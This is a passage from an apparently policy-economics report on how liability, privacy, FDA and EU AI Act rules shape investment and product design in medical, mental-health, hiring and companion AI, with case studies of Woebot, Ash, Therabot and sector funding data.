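Congress addressed the cause in 1998 by exempting material suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. It didn't rise above its normal level, which suggests that many of the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed.

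Galasso and Luo expect the same mechanism in AI and robotics, where a few large companies sell a general-purpose input to many small ones. A startup that builds a diagnostic tool or an AI companion usually rents its model from a larger developer. If the startup goes bankrupt after harming someone, the injured person may sue the developer, which may have earned very little from that customer. The developer could then refuse to serve any startup building that kind of product. Startups that can run an openly released model themselves would still have an alternative, as the foreign implant makers did.

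A supplier withdraws from whichever use it thinks most likely to bring expensive and unpredictable lawsuits. That could be a lightly regulated use, so supplier withdrawal doesn't necessarily favour AI companions over medical AI. Approval before sale didn't guarantee that suppliers would stay either, since Vitek's implant had passed FDA review in 1983.

Lawsuits aimed at manufacturers themselves seem to do less lasting damage. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product to the FDA in the affected category. The decline didn't spread to other categories, even closely related ones, and submissions recovered soon after the litigation ended.

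The companies kept filing patents throughout, so they appear to have delayed launches rather than abandoned research. Galasso and Luo point out that redesigning a product during a lawsuit can help plaintiffs argue that the original was defective, and that companies may prefer to wait until the case clarifies what courts and regulators will require. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer. The contrast with the implant shock makes sense because manufacturers defend products they depend on, and DuPont had almost no implant business to defend.

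### Privacy law and American investors in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and restricted how companies collect and use personal data. Its effect on venture capital matters because investors decide early which products get built. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds that involved US investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the others.

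Part of this was a change in how Americans invested. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of an earlier National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) draft, reports that rounds combining US and EU investors became much more common. In these rounds, the Americans increasingly left the lead to a European partner, who could assess the legal risk for them. In the earlier draft, the number of European deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the money invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. Investment by Europeans did not decline significantly. The American pullback eased over time, as one would expect if investors were partly reacting to an unfamiliar law.

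These findings show investment moving between places, but they can't establish that it moved between uses. An American fund that passed over a European data company may have backed a similar one at home, leaving the global mix of products unchanged. The comparison of data-heavy industries with others is closer to the question about AI. But Jin and colleagues didn't track individual dollars between industries, so the relative fall of 19.2% could mean that investors moved money from data-heavy industries to others or only that they put less into data-heavy ones.

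The GDPR also applies to AI products in both heavily and lightly regulated sectors. A companion app that stores months of intimate conversation handles at least as much personal data as a hiring tool, so the law gives investors no obvious reason to prefer the app. The study is more useful as evidence of how quickly investors respond to regulation and how it affects new companies. Investors reacted soon after the law took effect, and NBER reports that companies raising money for the first time lost more funding than those that had raised money before.

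### Estimated effects

None of the estimates below is itself a diversion ratio, although the YouTube figures allow a rough calculation of one.

| Rule or shock | Study | Effect on the restricted segment | Receiving segment observed? | What happened there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on ads and features for children's videos | Johnson and colleagues | Uploads down 18% at children's channels and 16% at mixed ones | Yes, but only for existing channels | At mixed channels, other videos replaced between none and about 45% of the lost children's videos |
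| Ban on targeted ads in children's games | Kircher and Foerderer | Less investment in the affected games | Not in the main findings | Unknown |
| Tighter rules on banks | Buchak and coauthors (2018) | Banks lent less in the more exposed counties | Yes | Shadow banks partly filled the gap; regulation explains about 60% of their growth |
| Lawsuits against implant suppliers | Galasso and Luo | Implant patents down 36% | Partly | Switching within companies explains at most 17% of the fall; movement between companies unknown |
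| Lawsuits against device makers | Galasso and Luo | New submissions about 40% less likely during litigation | Yes, within the same companies | The decline did not spread to other categories |
| GDPR | Jin and colleagues | Rounds with US but no EU investors down 19.2% in data-heavy European industries, relative to the comparison groups | Only as a comparison group | Movement between uses unknown |

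## How developers change a product so that a stricter rule does not apply

A developer facing a costly rule can comply, leave the sector, or reposition the product by changing its claims, features or users so that the rule no longer applies. Repositioning keeps the investment in a sector such as health care or hiring, so it counts as neither redirection nor shrinkage, but the rule still changes what the developer builds.

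Plant breeders changed their products to avoid a stricter rule long before AI companies did. The EU strictly controls crops altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for making targeted changes to genes, and over two decades it approved only one application to plant such a crop. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes how seed companies responded by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and breeding from the plants with useful traits, such as tolerance of a herbicide. EU law left this older technique, mutagenesis, almost unregulated. Burk, a law professor, calls such work "perverse innovation" because the ingenuity goes into escaping the rule. The outcome may also have been perverse, since random mutations are harder to predict than targeted changes, and some mutagenic crops had to leave the market because they contained raised levels of natural toxins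 such as cyanide.

Early American rules also depended on the technique used. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Tales of Woe*, a polemic against biotechnology regulation, researchers needed prior approval to release a recombinant organism but faced no comparable blanket restriction on a nearly identical one made by mutagenesis. Burk doesn't estimate how much breeding work moved from one technique to the other. Mutagenesis was already decades old, so the rules probably revived an existing method more than they led to a new one.

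Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016) mentions similar cases from other industries. Chrysler's PT Cruiser had a shape that let it count as a light truck under environmental rules. Aereo, a television service, built an elaborate antenna system to exploit a gap in copyright law, but it lost in court.

Burk suggests that regulation should tolerate a workaround that is a real invention and penalise a trivial one, much as patent law does. Patent law encourages competitors to "invent around" a patent, since that may produce something new, but penalises those who merely swap one part for a known equivalent. For an AI product, the corresponding question is whether repositioning changes what the product does to its users or only how the company describes it.

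### Finding the trigger

The developer first finds the fact that brings the product under the rule, which may be a claim in an advertisement, who reads the output, the kind of data the software takes in, or how much of a decision it makes. The developer then changes that fact, checks that the rest of the product and its marketing match the change, and launches. The table gives examples from American medical rules and, in the last row, from the EU's AI Act.

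| What the developer changes | Version under the strict rule | Version outside it, or one regulators don't pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Helps manage stress |
| User | Recommends a treatment to a patient | Recommends it to a doctor who can check the reasons |
| Input | Reads a scan | Summarises what a radiologist found on the scan |
| Urgency | Predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours | Predicts long-term risk |
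| Degree of automation | Ranks job applicants | Converts their CVs into a standard format |

Repositioning usually reduces revenue, because the developer has to limit what the product does or what it is marketed to do. The earlier medical tool example shows how much revenue a developer might give up. Under the full approval burden, the tool was worth $1.1 million and the companion app $47.0 million. Suppose the developer drops the medical claim and launches at once. After $20 million in development costs, the repositioned tool is worth more than the approved one if it earns at least $6.3 million a year, about a fifth of the original $30 million margin. It has to earn over $20 million a year, or two-thirds of the original margin, to be worth more than the companion app.

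A developer that can keep most of its revenue after repositioning its product has little reason to switch to companion apps. One that would keep between a fifth and two-thirds of its revenue would reposition rather than seek approval, but would prefer a companion app to repositioning.

### The wellness and decision-support exemptions

Congress created both of the main American exemptions for medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The first covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under the FDA's current guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), the maker must intend the product only for general wellness, and the product must pose a low risk.

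Small differences in how an app describes its purpose can affect whether the FDA enforces its device rules. An app that claims to "manage stress" is a wellness product, while one that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder is not. The FDA also accepts an intermediate claim that tracking sleep, work and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". An app that makes this claim may legally be a device, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it. The FDA warns that being covered by this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

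The FDA looks at a product's advertising, user interface and functions, so a company can't avoid the stricter rule just by changing what its website says. A wellness product may suggest that a user see a professional, for example, but it can't name a disease or call a reading abnormal. A developer who wants the exemption therefore has to remove features as well as claims.

The low-risk condition mainly concerns physical dangers. A product fails it if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses something like a laser that could hurt people without specific controls. A chatbot does none of these things, though a regulator could argue that one for distressed people also needs controls. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI-enabled products and leaves open questions about generative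 ones.

In July 2025, the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device. The agency's January 2026 guidance widened the exemption for wearable sensors, allowing them to report blood pressure for wellness purposes if the maker had validated the values. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), going straight to market can significantly affect a company's strategy, costs and launch date.

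The decision-support exemption covers some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions in the law:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional rather than to a patient.
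- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The third condition used to affect how developers designed their software. In 2022, the FDA decided that only software offering several options could meet it. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics said this forced developers to invent choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one answer. That would be perverse innovation, since the extra options would have helped the company avoid the stricter rule without helping the doctor.

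The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The agency can also change its enforcement policy without a new law. A startup that builds its business on this policy therefore takes some legal risk. The FDA issued the January revisions without asking for public comment, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA replaced the decision-support document again later that month.

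### Notes instead of diagnoses

AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes, show that health products outside device regulation can attract large investments. A scribe that only records and summarises generally does not count as a medical device. Investors put about $800 million into scribe startups in 2024, roughly double the year before, according to PitchBook figures published in the Financial Times. Abridge, one of the largest, raised $550 million in two rounds in 2025. By comparison, Aidoc, which sells FDA-cleared software for flagging urgent findings on scans, raised $150 million that July, including a $40 million credit line.

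Hospitals' spending follows a similar pattern. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that US health care spent about $1.4 billion on AI in 2025, and that three-quarters of this went to largely administrative products, with $600 million spent on AI scribes and $450 million on coding and billing software.

Factors other than the FDA explain most of this. Almost every doctor writes notes, but only some read scans, and an AI scribe saves time from the first day without anyone having to prove that patients live longer. Language models also became good at summarising conversation only in about 2023, when software for reading images had already been on sale for years. Diagnostic companies can still raise large sums. HeartFlow, for example, raised more than $300 million by going public in August 2025.

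Rad AI and Aidoc sell to roughly the same customers in radiology. Rad AI drafts the conclusions of reports from findings that a radiologist has dictated, while Aidoc's software analyses the scans. By mid-2025, Rad AI had raised well under half of Aidoc's total of about $370 million. Two companies are weak evidence, but if device regulation were the main thing holding investors back, Rad AI should have had an advantage because it avoids that regulation.

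Under the 2026 guidance, software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary, including a specific diagnosis, can now avoid enforcement, but it becomes a regulated device if it also examines the image. A company that sells report-writing software therefore has a reason to keep adding diagnostic suggestions based on text and leave image analysis to others. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told an FDA committee in November 2025 that AI scribes may also move toward diagnosis in mental health care.

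### Therapy chatbots and the word "treat"

These exemptions are hardest to apply in mental health, because a conversation about stress and one about depression can use the same software and even the same words. Mental health also has the most plausible case of a product closing because of regulation. Woebot, a chatbot launched in 2017, led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Its developer retired the app on 30 June 2025.

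In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization. Meeting them was already a problem before Woebot began adding generative AI. When it did, the FDA had published no guidance on how to test a product built on a large language model, so the company couldn't be confident that the agency would accept a study it planned.

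Woebot had wanted to sell an authorized treatment. In 2021, the FDA gave its product for postpartum depression a Breakthrough Device Designation, which offers more contact with the agency during development but is not an approval. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that investors put $90 million into the company that same year. Woebot had raised $123 million in total by the time it closed the app.

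But the closed app didn't need FDA authorization to stay on sale. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* includes a notice that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's products for adults, adolescents or new mothers. Woebot had therefore already repositioned, or had at least kept a version outside the approval system. The company needed authorization to move into a better business, in which it could claim to treat a disorder and ask insurers to pay.

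Commercial pressure helps explain why Woebot gave up its old business. The app was free to use, according to New Atlas' *Therapy shock*, although the company also sold services to health-care organisations. Its messages came from a bank that designers and mental health experts had approved in advance, according to *Woebot* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. That made the bot predictable, but it must have seemed stiff to many users after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

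FDA authorization might not have saved Woebot either. Pear Therapeutics had three FDA-authorized apps for addiction and insomnia, but it earned only about $12.7 million in 2022 because insurers were slow to pay. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Medicare introduced payment codes for some digital mental health treatments in 2025, but only for FDA-authorized products, and by then Woebot had little time left to benefit.

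Darcy also had a reason to blame the regulator rather than the product. But she then kept nine people to work on something new that would avoid the FDA, which supports her account. That makes Woebot one of the few documented cases in which an AI team left a regulated use and said regulation was the reason. Most likely, approval costs and missing guidance blocked the profitable version, while free and more fluent competitors made the unregulated version hard to sustain. Without the company's financial accounts, nobody can say how much each contributed.

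Researchers at Dartmouth College took the opposite approach with Therabot and gathered clinical evidence first. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes it as the first generative mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told the FDA committee that models trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts had given unsafe or ineffective responses, so his team had experts write the training conversations by hand.

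In the trial, published in March 2025, Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. After eight weeks, participants with depression who had used Therabot had improved by an average of 7.9 points on a 27-point scale, compared with 4.2 points for those on the waiting list. The trial became known for a 51% fall in depression symptoms, but that figure includes improvement people would probably have made anyway. Subtracting the waiting group's improvement leaves roughly half of the 7.9 points.

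Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gives the evidence for Therabot the highest rating, but it may not be enough for the FDA. The trial's control group was on a waiting list, and people who know they are waiting for treatment may improve less than people who receive some other form of attention. The agency's advisers doubted that waiting lists were ideal controls for such studies. Staff also watched every conversation and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. A cheap app on sale to millions would not normally have that supervision, so the trial provides little evidence of how safe Therabot is without it.

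### Ash, Yara and the case for avoiding approval

Slingshot AI avoided having to study its chatbot, Ash, before selling it by describing it as a wellbeing app for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. Ash launched in July 2025 with $93 million from investors. In slides for an FDA committee, Slingshot AI reported that 72% of users in a ten-week study with New York University became less lonely. The slides show no comparison group, so some of those users might have become less lonely without Ash.

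Slingshot says on its website that Ash isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders. When John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, asked how the company separated wellness from medical use, its representative Thomas Hull pointed to repeated disclosures before and during use. These disclosures inform users but can't control who opens Ash or what they bring up. In one of Slingshot's own demonstrations, a user says they have obsessive-compulsive disorder and want advice about washing their hands on a trip.

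Ash's handling of that user is a reasonable argument in the company's favour. In the slides, a general chatbot immediately gives a packing list of sanitiser and wipes, which might reinforce the compulsion, while Ash asks how the person has managed travel before. When another user is still chatting at 3 a.m., Ash suggests sleep and the general chatbot suggests more topics. Slingshot chose these examples, but if Ash behaves this way consistently, its repositioning passes part of Burk's test, because the company changed how Ash responds to users as well as how it labels the product.

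Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that the line between wellness and medicine is flawed because a user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Hull wanted the FDA to keep its current approach, and argued that the benefits of access outweigh the remaining risk, which he considers low. Zuckerman's objection is stronger for an app that sells emotional support than for a sleep tracker. People seek emotional support when they are distressed, so the app's maker should expect some users to be ill.

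Yara AI had the same freedom to launch but closed anyway. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood wrote that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). Braidwood told Fortune (2025) that the company had also run out of money in July, but that he was reluctant to pitch to an interested venture fund while he had these concerns. Light regulation evidently isn't always enough to keep a product on the market, and in this case a founder's fear of causing harm partly took the place of an approval requirement.

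Several states have tried to stop companies from avoiding stricter rules by marketing therapy chatbots as wellness products. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) describes the result as a patchwork. Illinois has prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000. Some apps responded by blocking users in states with bans. Earkick, a mental health app, stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a chatbot for self-care. If the software stayed the same, Earkick repositioned the product by changing only its description.

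### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to consider what evidence the agency should require for therapy chatbots. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the agency asked its advisers to imagine a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. It then asked about a version sold without a prescription, one that also diagnosed depression, and one for children. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that the questions left some members visibly taken aback.

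The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee was more comfortable with chatbots treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. For a chatbot that works without a clinician, members wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, possibly showing that it performs as well as one with human involvement. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) adds that the committee wanted few patients excluded from trials, a plan for passing users to a human, and monitoring for overuse after launch. These requests are sensible for a product that might miss signs of suicide, but they would make approval far more expensive than launching a wellness product, which would give developers a stronger incentive to avoid the word "treat".

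The advice hasn't yet become a usable set of requirements. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026), who writes for the maker of a mental health app, found no public follow-up from the FDA by 29 September 2026. None of the 1,614 authorizations on the agency's list of AI devices was for a generative mental health product. In July 2026, the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but the app is not conversational AI.

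A developer of a generative therapist would therefore be the first to seek approval for its kind of device. Stern found that companies in that position waited 34% longer. Grace Chang of Kintsugi, one of the committee's public speakers, was preparing an application for software that screens for depression by analysing a person's voice. She complained of long regulatory cycles and unclear prospects for payment. The two problems compound each other, because a startup has to spend investors' money on approval before it knows whether anyone will pay for the product.

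### Tools that "assist" a recruiter or a lender

Developers of hiring tools can change how much of the decision the tool automates instead of what they claim it does. New York City's audit law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law does not apply if the employer gives the score the same weight as several other factors, even if recruiters in practice interview only the highest-scoring applicants.

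Few employers have published evidence of compliance. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that human involvement took them outside the law's scope. Employers make that judgement privately, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer has kept its tool outside the law's scope or is ignoring the law.

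New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with its audit requirement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. An employer that expects no inspection has little reason to demand a different product, and the vendor has little reason to build one. The New York evidence therefore can't show how developers would respond to an enforced audit requirement.

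Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system in a high-risk field such as recruitment can avoid being classed as high-risk if it doesn't pose a significant risk or materially influence decisions. It must do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself but must document it before launch and show the documentation to the authorities on request.

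The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as performance at work or economic situation. Software that converts CVs into a common format could qualify for the exception, but software that scores applicants on their experience almost certainly couldn't. Its developer would have to remove the ranking, which is often what customers wanted to buy. Adding a recruiter who approves the ranking would not be enough. Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, the exception should therefore encourage developers to build simpler hiring tools more than to disguise the same ones.

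Lenders have less room to avoid stricter rules this way. American credit law regulates the decision itself, so it still applies if a lender describes its model as an assistant. In Europe, the credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws heavily on it. The AI Act does leave one opening, because it classes creditworthiness scoring as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A vendor could sell a fraud score that in practice also screens out people with unusual finances, though a regulator could look at how lenders use it.

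A hiring tool that escapes audits and conformity assessments can still lead to discrimination claims. In 2024, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, proceed with a case against the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. Workday maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions. If that defence fails, vendors will have less to gain from describing their products as assistants.

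### Chatbots with no stated purpose

A general-purpose chatbot can avoid the medical rules without being repositioned, because its maker never claims a medical purpose for it. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a tool for almost everything, but in January 2026 it said that more than 230 million people a week asked the chatbot about health and wellness. The company introduced a dedicated health section at the same time and said the section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

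FDA regulations allow the agency to infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from what the company says. A health section that can connect to medical records therefore gives the FDA more evidence of an intended medical use than a plain chat window does. So far, the agency has focused on other products. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair opened the November meeting by saying that it would not focus on broadly available generative tools. Several speakers raised them anyway. William Agnew and Desmond Ong described widespread, unregulated use of these tools for mental health support, and Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices.

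This gap puts specialised apps at a disadvantage. In another of Slingshot's demonstrations, a user asks whether the chatbot can act like a therapist. Ash replies that it isn't one and can help only with non-clinical challenges. The general chatbot says yes, adds that it has no licence, and offers to teach several therapeutic techniques. A wellness company has to avoid that answer to protect its exemption. After the Illinois ban, Ash showed people there a message in which Slingshot complained that the law shut out apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots alone. Slingshot has an obvious interest in saying so, but users who lose a specialised app can turn to a general one within minutes. Whether that makes them more or less safe depends on which of the two gives better answers.

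The FDA would have difficulty approving the general chatbot as a medical device even if it wanted to. Wang and colleagues explain that an evaluator can test a task-specific model against a known target and within a defined range of inputs. A melanoma detector's inputs are pictures of skin, and a pathologist can establish which ones show cancer. A general-purpose model has no such defined range, and its performance on broad benchmarks may reveal little about how it handles a particular patient. The FDA would have to choose which uses to test, and the maker could change the model a few weeks later.

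Regulators have mostly based new duties on what a chatbot claims or who uses it. California prohibits names and branding that imply an AI system holds a health-care licence, and some states have separate laws for AI companions. *Can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026) found that no chatbot was authorized to diagnose a mental disorder as of October 2026, but a user who asks for a diagnosis may still get something close to one.

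The EU's AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models and to run safety evaluations on the most powerful ones, but it doesn't require them to prove that the models' medical or hiring advice is sound. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose also becomes responsible as its provider. An employer that officially adopts a chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become subject to all the duties for high-risk systems. A recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into the same chatbot and asks for the best five would be much harder to detect.

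## What AI investment data show so far

Woebot's closure and Ash's wellness label show how rules can affect a single product. If rules also move large amounts of money between sectors, that should appear in investment data, which cover tens of thousands of AI companies. The data allow a rough comparison of sectors, but inferring what investors would have funded under different rules is much harder.

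### Funding and revenue by sector

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a detailed breakdown of private investment, such as venture capital and private equity, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. These companies received $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

| Focus area | Private investment in 2025 ($ billion) | Share of all private AI investment |
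|---|---|---|
| AI models, infrastructure, research and governance | 143.2 | 41.6% |
| Medical and healthcare | 11.8 | 3.4% |
| Pharmaceutical | 10.6 | 3.1% |
| Fintech | 6.5 | 1.9% |
| Creative, music and video | 4.2 | 1.2% |
| Entertainment | 3.7 | 1.1% |
| HR technology | 2.2 | 0.6% |

In these figures, the regulated sectors together received more money than entertainment. Medical AI alone received about three times as much as entertainment, and about 1.5 times as much as entertainment and creative tools combined. Investment also doesn't fall as rules get stricter. Medicine has the strictest rules of these sectors and received the most, while hiring tools have much lighter rules and received less than entertainment.

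The AI Index has no category for AI companions, but user spending suggests a small market. The app-tracking firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that companion apps would take in about $120 million that year through Apple's and Google's app stores. HeartFlow's heart-scan software alone brought in slightly more than that in 2024. Menlo Ventures estimated that American health care spent more than ten times as much on AI in 2025.

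Appfigures also counted 337 companion apps that were earning money, 128 of which had launched in 2025. Developers can evidently launch these apps quickly and cheaply. Uneven rules could therefore greatly change the number of companion apps in an app store while hardly affecting investment totals.

### What the categories hide

Medicine's lead over entertainment in AI funding depends on counting every health product as regulated. Menlo estimates that three-quarters of AI spending in American health care went to largely administrative products, most of which need no FDA authorization. If investors had divided their money the same way, only about $2.9 billion of the $11.8 billion would have gone to clinical products, less than entertainment received. This is only an illustration, because hospitals' purchases are a poor guide to investors' choices, but it shows that a sector's total funding is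 not a direct measure of funding for regulated AI. The totals for fintech and HR technology have the same problem, because they include payment and payroll companies as well as lenders and makers of hiring tools.

Some investment in companionship is also counted in the largest category, infrastructure. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* classifies model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as IT infrastructure, and xAI added companion characters to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. If 3% of the $143.2 billion that the AI Index assigns to models and infrastructure paid for companionship, that would exceed all investment in entertainment. The same models are also used to answer health questions and write hospital notes, so there is no obvious way to divide their cost between uses.

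The databases also differ on 2025 investment in generative AI companies, which Stanford HAI puts at $170.9 billion and the OECD at $35.3 billion. The OECD counts only venture capital, but its total for all AI companies, $258.7 billion, is three-quarters of Stanford's, so most of the gap in the generative AI figures must come from how the two sources classify companies. For health, drugs and biotechnology combined, the OECD reports $20 billion, while the three closest categories in Stanford's AI Index total $27.2 billion.

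A few deals dominate all these totals. According to the OECD, deals of more than $100 million made up 73% of the value of AI venture capital in 2025, and the five largest totaled nearly $63 billion. The median deal was $5 million. OpenAI's $40 billion round, announced in March 2025, was larger than that year's investment in all the other areas in the table combined. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows similar concentration in Europe, where infrastructure took 65% of AI venture capital in 2025 but one combination of investor and country accounted for most of that. Counting only the rows for EU member states lowers the share to 28%.

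The number of newly funded companies is a better measure than dollars invested of which products people choose to build, because OpenAI counts only once however much it raises. But this number doesn't distinguish companies that make AI medical scribes from those that make diagnostic tools.

### Why the sectors would differ anyway

Even if the categories were perfect and medicine still received three times as much investment as entertainment, uneven rules could be reducing investment in medicine. Without them, it might have received six times as much, because health care makes up more than a sixth of the American economy and insurers pay large sums for single procedures.

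Companies have trouble charging for consumer AI apps. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give up all generative AI for a month. In early 2026 the average was $125, but the median was only $11.40. Most people use the tools free or for very little. The difficulty of charging would hold down investment in consumer apps regardless of regulation, and it probably explains part of entertainment's low total.

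Other differences favour consumer apps. A companion app can reach its users on the day it launches, while a company selling to hospitals has to persuade several departments, connect its software to patient records and train the staff. Many hospitals take a year or more to buy. Diagnostic developers also need medical data, which they often can't get. These obstacles could lead a team to avoid medicine even if FDA clearance were automatic.

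Adoption figures help little because they mostly cover businesses, while the customers for AI companions are individuals. In the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI uses, 88% of organisations said they used AI in at least one business function in 2025. Use in risk and compliance was low in most industries but high in financial services. Regulation may have raised demand there, since banks must do a lot of compliance work that AI can speed up. Strict rules can therefore discourage some AI products while creating demand for others.

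The history of autonomous vehicles suggests that safety rules alone don't drive investors away. Between 2012 and 2022, AI companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles attracted $147.4 billion in venture capital, more than any other industry, according to the OECD. They raised this money even though a fault in a self-driving car can kill, and developers often need permits to test and operate on public roads. Investors evidently thought the possible reward was worth the wait. Strict rules may still have reduced the amount invested or kept out smaller companies.

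The OECD's figures for investment in AI for health care, drugs and biotechnology rose from about $8 billion in 2019 to $25 billion in 2021, then fell to $12 billion in 2023. The OECD attributes the rise to the COVID-19 pandemic. The later fall of 52% matched the fall in venture capital for all AI, and health's share stayed at just under 10%. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, reduced investment in medical AI.

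By 2025, investment in health AI had recovered to $20 billion, but its share of all AI investment had fallen to about 8%. That seems to be mainly because $109.3 billion went to infrastructure and model developers, which serve every sector. Among all other AI companies, health's share was 13%. The fall is therefore weak evidence that investors moved from medicine to entertainment.

### What investors expected from the EU AI Act

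The AI Act offers a better test than sector totals because it puts strict duties on some uses of AI and few on others, and has clear dates. The German organisation appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI, worked with national AI associations to survey 113 startups and 15 venture capital firms about the draft law (*AI Act Impact Survey*, 2022). The investors expected to move money toward low-risk systems and, to some extent, toward non-AI startups and startups outside Europe.

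These answers are the most direct evidence that investors think in the way the claim requires, but they are stated intentions from a tiny sample. Only about 60% of the investors had looked into the Act beforehand, and those only superficially. Most answered before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 changed what investors wanted to fund. appliedAI also had a policy aim, since it recommended narrowing the high-risk category.

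The answers also suggest less redirection than the headline does. appliedAI summarises the investors as significantly less likely to fund high-risk startups and only slightly more likely to fund low-risk ones. In one passage, the full report mentions a possible minor decline for the low-risk group. If investors cut high-risk funding heavily and raised low-risk funding slightly, most of the money would leave European AI, and the diversion ratio would be low. One investor reported having already moved a high-risk European startup to the United States, instead of moving money to another use, because of the risk of "this kind of regulations".

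The survey also includes an interview with a startup that worked in both health care and music. It was developing software to warn intensive-care staff when a patient's brain pressure was about to rise dangerously, but its founders were seriously considering giving up high-risk work for the creative arts, "which is also fun, but it won't save lives". Certification as a medical device would cost €300,000 to €400,000, and the company expected to wait about 12 months before an assessor could start. The AI Act would add further requirements.

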